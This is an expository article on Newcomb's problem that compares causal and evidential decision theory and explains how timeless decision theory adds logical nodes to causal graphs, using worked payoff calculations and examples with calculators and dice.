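# Timeless decision theory and CDT+E: adding predictor correlations to causal decision theory

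## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and CDT+E are two proposals in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions given its beliefs and goals. Both start from causal decision theory (CDT), which scores an action by what it would cause. CDT gives no weight to a correlation between the agent's choice and an event that the choice cannot influence. This rarely matters, but it matters a great deal when someone has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction, because past events then reflect, fairly accurately, a decision the agent has not yet made. CDT's older rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), scores an action by the expected outcome given that the agent takes it, so it gives weight to every correlation, including misleading ones.

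Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) and CDT+E, a proposal posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in 2014, are both attempts to find a position between causal and evidential decision theory. The E stands for entanglement, the relation between two decisions that would produce the same action given the same beliefs. The test case for both proposals is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

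### Two boxes and a forecast

A predictor sets two boxes in front of an agent. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, the predictor forecast which the agent would do, put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing, and then left. The agent knows all of this, and knows that the predictor has been right in 99% of past cases. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this 99% figure.

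William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought up the puzzle in 1960. A mutual friend at Princeton told the philosopher Robert Nozick about it in 1963 at a cocktail party, which Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended" (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". His version closes a loophole by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty if it forecasts that the agent will leave the choice to a random event, such as a coin flip.

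The payoffs are these.

| | Opaque box full (forecast: one-box) | Opaque box empty (forecast: two-box) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

There is a simple argument for each choice. The argument for one-boxing is based on expected money. The predictor almost certainly foresaw the agent's choice, so an agent that one-boxes almost certainly gets the million, while an agent that two-boxes almost certainly finds an empty box and gets only $1,000. Anyone who wants money should therefore one-box.

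The argument for two-boxing uses dominance. One action dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Here there are two possible states, a full opaque box and an empty one, and the state has not changed since the predictor left. In each column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Yudkowsky, who does not accept the conclusion, illustrates the argument with an opaque box that has no back, so that a friend can see inside but cannot signal to the agent. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* lets the friend signal her advice, which is to take both boxes whether she sees a million dollars or nothing. Since the agent knows in advance what she would advise, it can follow the advice without looking at her, even if she does not exist.

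Martin Gardner presented the puzzle to the readers of *Scientific American* in July 1973, and Nozick went through their letters. In the resulting column, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick counts 89 of the first 148 correspondents for one-boxing and 37 for two-boxing. Five more suggested some way of cheating, and the remaining 17 held that the conditions or the predictor were impossible. These readers chose to write in, so the ratio shows little more than that neither answer is eccentric. Nozick was more interested in how seldom either side could explain what was wrong with the other's reasoning. Many one-boxers took the dominance argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this too simple, because a two-boxer fully expects to go home with $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best.

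### When dominance is a safe guide

Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning can fail when an act affects which state holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study for an exam because she reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as independent of what she does, when studying makes passing more likely.

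Expected utility corrects the mistake. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives passing a utility of 5 if the student doesn't study and 1 if she does, and failing a utility of −2 if she doesn't study and −8 if she does. Not studying therefore has the higher utility whether she passes or fails. But she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

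Dominance is a safe guide only when the states are independent of the actions, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what "independent" means. Two things are probabilistically independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. They are causally independent if neither influences the other. The student's case is easy because both kinds of independence fail. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it, since learning the choice greatly changes their probability. Requiring probabilistic independence before applying dominance leads to EDT, while requiring only causal independence leads to CDT.

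Nozick also showed that whether an action dominates depends on how one describes the states. Suppose the two states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". If the predictor is right, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it is wrong, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Neither action dominates under this description, although the boxes and the money are the same as before. A defender of two-boxing therefore has to explain why the states should be described by the box's contents. The usual explanation is that the agent's choice causally affects whether the predictor is right but not what the box contains.

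### Seeing a wet sidewalk and making one

Causal graphs can be used to define the difference between the two kinds of independence precisely. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose a woman sells umbrellas from a stall, and it rains on half of all mornings. On rainy mornings, the sidewalk beside her stall is wet with probability 0.9, and she sells out with probability 0.9. On dry mornings, a sprinkler wets the sidewalk with probability 0.1, and she sells out with probability 0.1. She earns $100 if she sells out and nothing otherwise.

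The graph has one arrow from rain to the wet sidewalk and one from rain to sales. It has no arrow between sidewalk and sales. Rain is a common cause of the two, and the probability of any complete combination is a product with one factor for each node:

P(rain, sidewalk, sales) = P(rain) × P(sidewalk | rain) × P(sales | rain)

The bar means "given". Suppose she arrives one morning and sees that the sidewalk is wet. She conditions on this news, which means she updates her probabilities and leaves every arrow in place. The probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability that she sells out becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the sidewalk is dry, the same calculation gives 0.18. Her expected takings are $82 after she sees a wet sidewalk and $18 after she sees a dry one.

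She would gain nothing by wetting the sidewalk herself with a hose, because its state would then no longer depend on rain. An intervention, written do(sidewalk = wet), models this by deleting the arrow from rain to sidewalk, dropping the factor P(sidewalk | rain), and setting the sidewalk variable to "wet". Rain keeps its original probability of 0.5, so the chance of selling out is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. She can expect $50 with or without the hose.

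The formalism comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Yudkowsky introduces it with his own example of a sidewalk, where the season affects both rain and sprinklers. He points out that one would find out that wet sidewalks do not cause rain by pouring water on the ground and then checking for rain. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains P(E | A) as the probability of E given that A happens, and P(E | do(A)) as the probability of E given that somebody makes A happen.

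Finally, the example illustrates screening off. If the vendor looks up and sees that it is raining, her chance of selling out is 0.9, and looking at the sidewalk doesn't change it. The sidewalk was evidence about her sales only because it was evidence about the rain. Once the common cause is known, its two effects are independent of each other.

EDT does not recommend the hose, because an evidential vendor would condition on everything she knows, including that she wetted the sidewalk herself, and a sidewalk she has just hosed is no evidence of rain. Glymour and Meek argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the disagreement between EDT and CDT comes from the distinction between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Newcomb's problem is difficult because the event and the action are the same, so the agent's own choice is the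 evidence. It is unclear whether the agent should regard that choice as coming from outside the system, like the hose, or as produced by the system, like the rain.

### The graph of Newcomb's problem

The Newcomb graph has four nodes: the agent's disposition, the prediction, the choice, and the payoff. The disposition is the agent's state of mind when the predictor examines it, which Yudkowsky sets at seven in the morning, an hour before the choice. One arrow runs from the disposition to the prediction, because the predictor bases its forecast on the disposition, and another runs from the disposition to the choice. The prediction node also represents the contents of the opaque box, since the prediction determines them. The prediction and the choice each have an arrow to the payoff, but no arrow connects them to each other.

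The disposition, like the rain, is a common cause. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a graph of the problem can leave it out, but then an arrow must run directly from choice to prediction to represent their correlation, and that arrow would not be causal. A graph in which every arrow is causal needs to include the disposition.

The simplest way to make the predictor in this graph 99% accurate is to assume that the agent always acts on its disposition and that the prediction matches the disposition 99% of the time. Utility equals dollars throughout.

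EDT conditions on the choice:

value of action a = sum over outcomes x of P(x | a) × u(x)

If the agent one-boxes, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. If it two-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.01. So:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore favours one-boxing by $979,000. It would still favour one-boxing if the predictor were only slightly better than chance. With accuracy q, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q, so one-boxing is better whenever q is above 0.5005. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out this threshold and thought it settled the problem.

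CDT replaces conditioning with intervention:

value of action a = sum over outcomes x of P(x | do(a)) × u(x)

The operation do(one-box) deletes the arrow from disposition to choice and sets the choice to one-boxing. No path then leads from the choice to the prediction, so the probability that the box is full keeps its earlier value, p.

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000 × p
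- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

The difference is exactly $1,000, whatever p is.

| Credence p that the box is full | CDT value of one-boxing | CDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

This calculation restates the dominance argument and shows why a CDT agent can act without settling on a value for p. An agent that knows it follows CDT, and knows that the predictor knows this too, will put p at about 0.01. It then expects $11,000 from taking both boxes, the same figure that EDT gives. The two theories disagree about what this agent would have received by one-boxing, which is $990,000 according to EDT and $10,000 according to CDT.

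CDT predates the intervention notation, and its case for two-boxing does not depend on that notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces CDT to a 1972 letter in which Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting outcomes by the probability of a conditional, such as "if the agent were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Because the choice does not cause the prediction, this conditional is as probable as a prediction of one-boxing. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis then formulated CDT without such conditionals, averaging instead over hypotheses about what the agent cannot influence. All these versions favour two-boxing by the same reasoning, so a critic who rejects two-boxing has to object to more than the rule for deleting arrows in a causal graph.

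### What the cut removes

The deleted arrow does, however, show exactly where the two theories part. Write d for the disposition. Under conditioning, the probability of a full box is

P(full | a) = sum over d of P(full | d) × P(d | a)

and under intervention it is

P(full | do(a)) = sum over d of P(full | d) × P(d)

The two lines differ only in their last factor. EDT lets the choice revise the agent's beliefs about its own earlier disposition, and CDT does not. Suppose the agent starts out undecided and gives each disposition a probability of one half. When it conditions on one-boxing, the probability of the one-boxing disposition rises to 1 and that of a full box rises from 0.50 to 0.99. When it conditions on two-boxing, the probability of a full box falls to 0.01. That difference of 98 percentage points in the chance of a million dollars is worth $980,000. Subtracting the $1,000 that a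 one-boxer gives up leaves EDT's margin of $979,000 for one-boxing. CDT cuts the arrow that carries the whole correlation between choice and prediction, so the difference in probability disappears and two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000.

If an agent already knew its disposition for certain, that knowledge would screen off its choice from the box's contents. The choice would give no further evidence about them, so even an agent that conditions on its choice would two-box. Yudkowsky recounts that Ellery Eells used a more elaborate argument of this kind to conclude that evidential theorists should take both boxes after all.

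One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether the cut is legitimate. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would estimate CDT's probabilities from data. An experimenter would find agents much like this one and randomly assign them actions from outside, so that the predictor could not have foreseen the assignment. The million would then turn up equally often for those who took one box and those who took two. That result would be correct, but a one-boxer will say that it concerns a different situation, because the real agent's choice comes from the disposition that the predictor examined rather than from outside. A two-boxer can answer that the origin of the choice makes no difference to the contents of the box, which are already fixed when the agent deliberates. Neither reply has done much to persuade the other side, and the dispute over which kind of agent ends up richer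 has not settled the matter either.

Leaving the arrow in place also causes a problem, because conditioning keeps every correlation. In Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case, a gene causes both a taste for gum and fatal throat abscesses. Chewing is therefore evidence of abscesses, although it does no harm and even helps. This case has the same causal graph as Newcomb's problem, since in both an earlier condition of the agent causes the act and also an outcome the agent cares about. Gibbard and Harper remarked that problems of this kind share Newcomb's structure. Nozick, who favoured two-boxing, challenged one-boxers to name a difference that would justify ignoring dominance in Newcomb's problem but obeying it in cases like the gum case. He also conceded that the dominant act is less clearly right in Newcomb's problem, and that two-boxers owed some explanation of why.

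TDT and CDT+E are attempts to find a rule that preserves the link between an agent's choice and the forecast of that choice, but ignores the link between the choice and a gene that merely tends to produce the same behaviour. The rule must also work by intervention on a causal graph, so that the agent still considers what would follow from its decision and does not choose actions for the good news they would bring. Intervening on the choice node removes both correlations, while conditioning on the choice keeps both. If such a rule exists, the intervention must be on another node, one that the standard graph of Newcomb's problem does not contain.

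## How timeless decision theory puts a computation into a causal graph

TDT supplies such a node. It represents the output of the computation that the agent carries out when it decides, and arrows run from it to the agent's action and to any accurate forecast of that action. Yudkowsky's argument for adding the node starts with two pocket calculators rather than Newcomb's problem. He shows that a graph of the calculators violates a condition that every causal graph has to meet, repairs the graph, and then treats a decision as another calculation.

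### The Markov condition

One can write a causal graph as a list of assignments, much as a programmer would. For the umbrella stall, the list is:

- rain ← f₁(u₁)
- sidewalk ← f₂(rain, u₂)
- sales ← f₃(rain, u₃)

Each function f always gives the same value for the same inputs, so all the uncertainty is in the u's, which statisticians call error terms. The name is a little misleading, because an error term covers any background fact the graph leaves out, such as whether the sprinkler ran or how many passers-by forgot their umbrellas.

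The Markov condition requires the error terms to be independent of one another:

P(u₁, u₂, u₃) = P(u₁) × P(u₂) × P(u₃)

Without this condition, the vendor could not multiply one factor per node to get the probability of a complete combination of values. Suppose the sprinkler ran only on market days, when the street is also full of customers. Then u₂ and u₃ would be correlated, and a wet sidewalk on a dry morning would be evidence of higher sales, although the graph implies that it is not. When the condition holds and all the direct causes of a variable are known, only its effects can provide more information about it from within the graph.

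Yudkowsky illustrates a violation with dice. Someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends them in sealed envelopes, one to Outer Mongolia and one to Neptune. At each place, a confederate rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. These two rolls are timed so that light could not travel from one to the other, so neither can influence the other.

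If a graph leaves the envelope in the error terms, it might have two separate pieces, each with an arrow from the local die to the local sum. Each piece is correct by itself. If the Mongolian die shows 5, for example, the sums from 6 to 11 are equally likely. But nothing connects the pieces, so the graph incorrectly makes the two sums independent. A 10 in Mongolia and a 4 on Neptune each have probability 1/12, so the graph implies a probability of 1/144 for both together. The true probability is zero, because a sum of 10 requires at least a 4 in the envelope, and the sum on Neptune must then be at least 5.

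The graph fails because the error terms of the two sums are the same number. Making the envelope its own node, with an arrow to each sum, fixes this. The only error terms left are the three separate die rolls, which are independent, so screening off works again. If you know that the envelope holds a 4, the sum on Neptune is equally likely to be any number from 5 to 10, whatever the confederate in Mongolia announces.

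Nothing travels between Mongolia and Neptune in this example, but news from one place changes what you should expect at the other. Yudkowsky adopts Pearl's principle that an unexplained correlation shows that a graph is incomplete. If two coins in distant places produced the same sequence for a thousand flips, people would look for an influence of one coin on the other, or for something that influenced both.

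### Two calculators and one product

The next example replaces the dice with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both will multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment and display the answer. You have checked both transistor by transistor and are satisfied that they will multiply correctly. You have not worked out the product, but a reliable source has told you that it is either 669186 or 669168. You have no reason to favour either number (Yudkowsky flipped a coin to decide which to list first), so you give each a probability of 50%.

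Some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number and cannot have a probability. Yudkowsky answers with a choice between two gambles. In the first, the objector dies if the product is 669186, and in the second, the objector dies unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who cannot do the multiplication will take the first gamble, and a series of such choices would show a degree of belief close to 50%. A decision theory has to weigh outcomes by some number, and it can use this degree of belief.

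The ordinary causal graph has a node for the factory that made both calculators, with an arrow to the state of each calculator. Each state has an arrow to its own display. The shared factory explains why the calculators are alike, and one might expect it to explain why their displays agree. It cannot do so once you have inspected the calculators. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, derives this result for two imaginary machines, one built by Mayan engineers and the other by mapmakers in Song-dynasty China. Let s₁ and s₂ be the states of the machines, o₁ and o₂ their outputs, and c any physical history that they share. Then:

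P(o₁, o₂, s₁, s₂) = sum over c of P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂) × P(s₁ | c) × P(s₂ | c) × P(c)

The first two factors do not involve c, so they can come out of the sum, and what remains inside it adds up to P(s₁, s₂). Dividing both sides by P(s₁, s₂) gives:

P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂)

The outputs are independent whatever c contains, so a more detailed history of the factory would not help. Independence gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% that both calculators display 669186. The right answer is 50%, because you know the calculators will agree.

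| Mongolia displays | Neptune displays | Ordinary graph | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | 50% |

Someone who trusted the ordinary graph would bet badly. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if Mongolia displays 669186 and Neptune displays 669168. The ordinary graph makes it worth $25, but Yudkowsky would not expect you to pay ten cents for it. Another ticket pays $2.10 if Mongolia displays 669186 or Neptune displays 669168. The ordinary graph gives this a 75% chance, so someone who trusted it would value the ticket at about $1.58 and refuse to pay $2 for it. In fact exactly one of the two conditions will hold, whichever number is the product, so buying the ticket for $2 guarantees a profit of ten cents.

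Yudkowsky's repair is the same as for the envelopes. He adds a node for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow to each display. Altair calls this a logical node and defines it as a node for the graph-builder's own uncertainty about a logical fact. Each display now has two parents, the state of its calculator and the product. Given two working calculators, the probability that both display 669186 is a sum over the two possible values of the product:

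0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 0.5

The two displays have separate nodes in the graph, even though they are expected to agree. Altair points out that they are different things in the world, and that one machine could have a faulty carrying mechanism. Separate nodes let the graph represent such faults, and the logical node then behaves like any hidden quantity that several instruments measure, such as the temperature of a bath with three thermometers in it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's shorter account of the theory, gives an example in which three slightly unreliable calculators work out 123 × 456. Two display 56,088 and one displays 56,086. Suppose that these are the only candidates, that they start out equally likely, and that each calculator errs independently 10% of the time. The displays then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the product is 56,088,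 and of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if it is 56,086, so the odds are nine to one in favour of 56,088.

A logical node is always latent, meaning nobody observes it directly. You find out what 678 × 987 is by looking at a physical process that you trust to track it, such as a calculator, a column of figures on paper, or your own mental arithmetic. Once you know the product, the displays of two calculators computing it are independent again, and any remaining doubt about them concerns local accidents, such as a stray particle hitting a transistor.

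### What inspection leaves open

If you inspected the dice and the envelopes beforehand, you still could not predict the rolls, but you would learn nothing about one sum from the other. Your remaining uncertainty about the roll on Neptune would come from how that die tumbled, and the roll in Mongolia gives you no information about that.

The calculators are different because your inspection has already given you every fact that determines the display. The wiring and the two numbers entered on the keypad allow only one result, 669186, but you haven't worked it out yet. Since both calculators must give the same result, once you see the answer on one, you know the answer on the other.

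A logically omniscient agent, meaning one that knows every consequence of its beliefs, would therefore not need the extra node. It would know from the inspection that each calculator will display 669186, so the ordinary graph would correctly give a probability of 1 × 1 = 1 that both do. Yudkowsky presents the logical node as a way to handle the limitation of agents that cannot work out everything their beliefs imply. He does not say how such an agent should arrive at its initial 50%, and deciding which computations should share a node is a separate problem.

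The method relies on a distinction between algorithms and computations. An algorithm, such as "multiply" or "multiply by 987", can give different outputs for different inputs. A computation is an algorithm with every input filled in, such as 678 × 987, so its output is fixed. Only a computation can have a logical node, because the node stands for one unknown value that must be the same wherever the computation runs. If the algorithm "multiply" had a node, the graph would require two calculators to give the same output even when they were multiplying different numbers.

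Similarly, two agents may follow the same decision theory and still choose differently because they have different information or want different things. These agents share an algorithm, but they share a computation only if the relevant inputs are also the same.

### The agent's decision as a logical node

In the second step, the agent represents its own decision as the output of a computation, which gives the decision a cause. The notation do(X = x) removes every arrow into X, but Yudkowsky considers it a misreading to conclude that an action has no cause. When the umbrella vendor wets the sidewalk with a hose, the vendor causes the wetness, and the vendor's decision has causes of its own. Deleting the arrow from rain to the wet sidewalk is accurate only if those causes are unrelated to the rain.

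Experimenters already take this into account. Someone testing whether wet sidewalks cause rain should flip a coin to decide when to pour the water, since otherwise they may wait for a shower to stop before going outside. Clinical researchers assign patients to treatments by coin flip or pseudo-random program for the same reason. Human judgement is affected by everything a person notices, including how ill a patient looks, so it tends to break the Markov condition.

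Researchers can safely use a pseudo-random program instead of a coin to assign patients in a drug trial, unless the same program, with the same starting number, has already assigned the same patients in a trial of another drug. The two sets of assignments would then match, although neither influenced the other. As with the calculators, the same computation would have run twice, and a causal graph without a node for that computation would give wrong probabilities.

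Newcomb's problem can also have this structure. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer and can be copied exactly. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings and runs the copy through the whole experiment, including a recorded announcement that the opaque box is already full or empty. The predictor fills the box if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same announcement and chooses. The box's contents are fixed before he chooses, as two-boxers insist, but the prediction can be wrong only if the hardware fails. For readers who doubt that a human mind could run on a computer, the example also works with any agent that does.

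The timeless decision diagram of this case has five nodes: Andy's state at seven, a logical node for the output of his decision computation, the prediction, the choice, and the payoff. As before, the prediction node also represents the contents of the box. The arrows run as follows:

- from Andy's state at seven to the prediction and to the choice
- from the logical node to the prediction and to the choice
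- from the prediction and from the choice to the payoff

No arrow connects the choice and the prediction, and none runs from Andy's state to the logical node. His state at seven determines which computation he will carry out, but it doesn't affect what that computation returns, just as a factory that builds a calculator doesn't affect the product of 678 and 987.

The graph of Newcomb's problem in the previous section used a single node, the disposition, for both the machinery that would produce the choice and the choice it would produce. Separating them changes what screens off the choice from the prediction. If the common cause at seven o'clock fully explained the correlation between choice and prediction, an observer who had examined Andy completely at seven would learn nothing about the box from his choice at eight. But an observer who has examined Andy completely and cannot work out what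 his machinery will do still learns a great deal about the box from his choice. So does Andy, who may know his own program in full but not know his decision until he has finished deliberating.

Suppose an observer has inspected Andy's state and thinks it 60% likely that he will one-box. The middle columns of the table compare the graph with and without the logical node. The last column uses the usual predictor, which is right 99% of the time, instead of the exact copy.

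| Choice and box | No logical node | Logical node, exact copy | Logical node, 99% predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, full | 36% | 60% | 59.4% |
| One-box, empty | 24% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Two-box, full | 24% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Two-box, empty | 16% | 40% | 39.6% |

The first column repeats the calculator mistake by assigning a 48% probability to a mismatch between Andy and an exact copy of him.

A predictor does not have to run a copy of Andy's deliberation, because a short computation can reliably give the result of a long one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the story of the young Gauss, who was told to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and saw at once that the answer was 5050. If the predictor's shortcut provably returns the same output as Andy's deliberation, the two can share a logical node. If the shortcut is only very accurate, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's logical node to an ordinary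 node for the prediction and attaches a probability to it, as in the last column.

He calls this reasoning somewhat ad hoc, because causal graphs were not designed for relations between mathematical facts. If A causes B and B causes C, someone who knows A can usually still learn something about C from B, but in a proof, anyone who knows that A is true, that A implies B, and that B implies C can already deduce C.

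### What the graph does and does not decide

The diagram only provides probabilities, and Yudkowsky stresses that one can use it without accepting TDT. A CDT agent could adopt the version with the 99% predictor and still intervene on the choice. The probability of a full box would then be 59.4% + 0.4% = 59.8% for either choice, so two-boxing would still be worth $1,000 more. TDT reaches a different answer because it scores choices by intervening on the logical node instead.

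Yudkowsky still thinks the diagram is a problem for CDT. He describes Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games in which the predictor was always right. When the next player takes one box, Bob confidently infers that it holds a million dollars. But on his own turn, he evaluates his options with a graph in which his choice has no connection to the box. For his own choice, he abandons the model that predicted everyone else's results. If the predictor simulates an exact copy of him, Bob also has to imagine the same computation returning "one box" in the simulation and "both boxes" in the room. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 is 669186 in Mongolia and 669168 on Neptune.

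Yudkowsky states a reply on behalf of causal theorists. They can suppose that an outsider presses the button, like the experimenter in the previous section who assigned actions at random. The press then doesn't come from Andy's computation, so no computation has two outputs. This is possible, just as it is possible to tamper with one calculator's display. The charge of inconsistency therefore holds only against someone who supposes that the imagined choice still comes from Andy's deliberation. Both sides can accept the same diagram and disagree about what an agent should suppose when it asks what would happen if it chose otherwise.

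### Whether the arrows are causal

The logical node in the calculator graph represents somebody's uncertainty about a computation. Yudkowsky warns against reading the graph literally, as if a mathematical fact caused a screen to light up. He does not claim that computations exist apart from the machines and brains that carry them out. Physics has no such objects, but it has no basic object called a calculator either, and graphs with a node for a calculator still make good predictions. He claims only that uncertainty about computations obeys the same rules of dependence, inference and screening off as uncertainty about causes.

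The examples support that claim, since the three noisy calculators provide evidence about the product just as three instruments provide evidence about a hidden quantity. The direction of the arrows can also be partly tested by experiment. If someone tampers with the Mongolian calculator so that it displays 669168, the one on Neptune will still display 669186. We should expect this if arrows run from the product to the displays and none runs between the displays or back to the product.

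The analogy fails for interventions on the logical node. The arrow from rain to sidewalk counts as causal because an experimenter could in principle seed the clouds and see whether the sidewalk gets wet. No experimenter can make 678 × 987 equal 669168 instead of 669186. Someone could enter different numbers and change the display, but the calculator would then be doing a different computation, and the product of the original numbers would stay the same.

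Yudkowsky's reason for pointing the arrow from Andy to an imperfect prediction has the same limitation. He argues that changing a parameter in Andy's algorithm would change the predictor's forecast, whereas changing the forecast would not change Andy. This is true, but changing the parameter is a physical change to Andy before the forecast, and CDT already counts its effects on the box. We can't learn from this experiment what would happen if the same, unchanged computation returned something else.

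In a variant of Newcomb's problem from Gardner's column, box B is transparent and holds a large number instead of money. The player receives a million dollars if the number is prime, and the predictor has chosen a prime only if it expects the player to take that box alone. Gardner remarked that no act of will can make a composite number prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that no act of will can change the output of one's own decision computation, which is just as fixed. He proposes saying that decisions determine outcomes rather than change them. This wording allows arrows out of a logical node, but a two-boxer can fairly object that it replaces the ordinary notion of causation with a weaker one.

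The literature has not settled on a name for these arrows. Yudkowsky notes that TDT counts as a causal decision theory if the test is whether a theory uses causal language, and Altair describes logical nodes as an addendum to CDT. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the paper that introduced TDT's successor, drops the causal label and uses the term "subjunctive dependence". Two things depend subjunctively on the same computation if both would have been different if its output had been different. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a woman who copies down what her calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. Two species could develop the same decision theory independently, so a common cause is not necessary.

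The new term is more accurate because it separates what the logical node shares with ordinary causes from what it does not. The node is well justified as a way of keeping probabilities consistent, and the calculator example shows that an agent without it will lose money. But *Functional Decision Theory* acknowledges that to intervene on the node, its agents must also evaluate suppositions that contradict logic, in which a fixed computation returns an output that it does not in fact return.

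## How timeless decision theory scores an action

TDT scores an action by supposing that the agent's decision computation returns it, and then working out what else would be different. Write N for the logical node that stands for the output of that computation. The rule is:

chosen action = argmax over a of Σ U(o) × P(o | do(N = a))

The sum is over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and "argmax" gives the action a that makes the sum largest. CDT uses the same formula with the physical action in place of N.

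Yudkowsky gives the rule only in words in his 2010 paper. He postpones a formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, which requires an option to look best even assuming the agent has decided on it. He had already written a formula in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a reply to Gary Drescher. That formula weights each outcome by the probability that it would follow if "this computation" yielded the action, given the rest of the universe.

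### The steps

1. Build a causal graph with logical nodes. In a large graph, as Altair describes it, the agent looks for nodes that are results of calculations and groups those that come from the same calculation. Each group gets a logical node with an arrow to every member. One of these logical nodes is N.
2. Condition on what is known about the starting state of the decision process, including its beliefs and its utility function.
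3. Set N to a possible output by intervention, deleting any arrows that run into it.
4. Let the change run down every arrow that leaves N, to the agent's own action, to copies and forecasts of it, and to their effects.
5. Work out the expected utility, repeat for the other outputs, and return the output with the highest score.

The second step keeps the agent from treating its decision as evidence about its own makeup. Suppose a gene gives people a taste for smoking and also causes cancer. An agent that can read its own utility function sees that it has the taste, so it knows that it probably has the gene. It raises its probability of cancer before it considers any action, and that probability then stays the same for every output.

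CDT also recommends smoking in this case, but Yudkowsky objects that it uses the wrong probability of cancer, namely the base rate. This objection applies only to a CDT agent that overlooks its own tastes, since one that takes them into account before it intervenes arrives at the same probability as TDT. TDT as Yudkowsky formulates it in the reply to Drescher does not cover an agent that cannot observe its own utility function.

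The calculation can refer to its own output, N, without circularity, because the agent needs only a variable that stands for the output, not the output's value. *Functional Decision Theory* cites Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation that shows how to build a data structure containing an accurate representation of itself. Yudkowsky suggests that setting N by intervention may also be necessary to prevent an infinite regress, in which an agent that tries to predict its decision by modelling its own deliberation must also model that model, and so on.

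### Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor

Take Andy's case again, in which the predictor runs an exact copy of him. Andy knows his state at seven o'clock, s, so the remaining probabilities multiply as follows:

P(N) × P(prediction | s, N) × P(choice | s, N) × P(payoff | prediction, choice)

Intervening on N drops the first factor and leaves the other three alone.

- do(N = one-box): the copy takes one box, so the predictor fills it, and Andy takes it alone. The value is 1 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000.
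- do(N = two-box): the copy takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and Andy takes both. The value is 1 × $1,000 = $1,000.

TDT therefore favours one-boxing by $999,000. Since P(N) has dropped out, Andy's own guess about what he will decide makes no difference to the scores. A CDT agent with the same graph does use that guess. If Andy thinks it 60% likely that he will one-box, the two calculations come out like this:

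| Node that Andy sets | Chance of a full box if he one-boxes | Chance of a full box if he two-boxes | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His choice (CDT) | 60% | 60% | $600,000 | $601,000 |
| N (TDT) | 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Andy and his copy both carry out the TDT calculation and get "one-box". With the usual 99% predictor, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000 under TDT, the same as under EDT.

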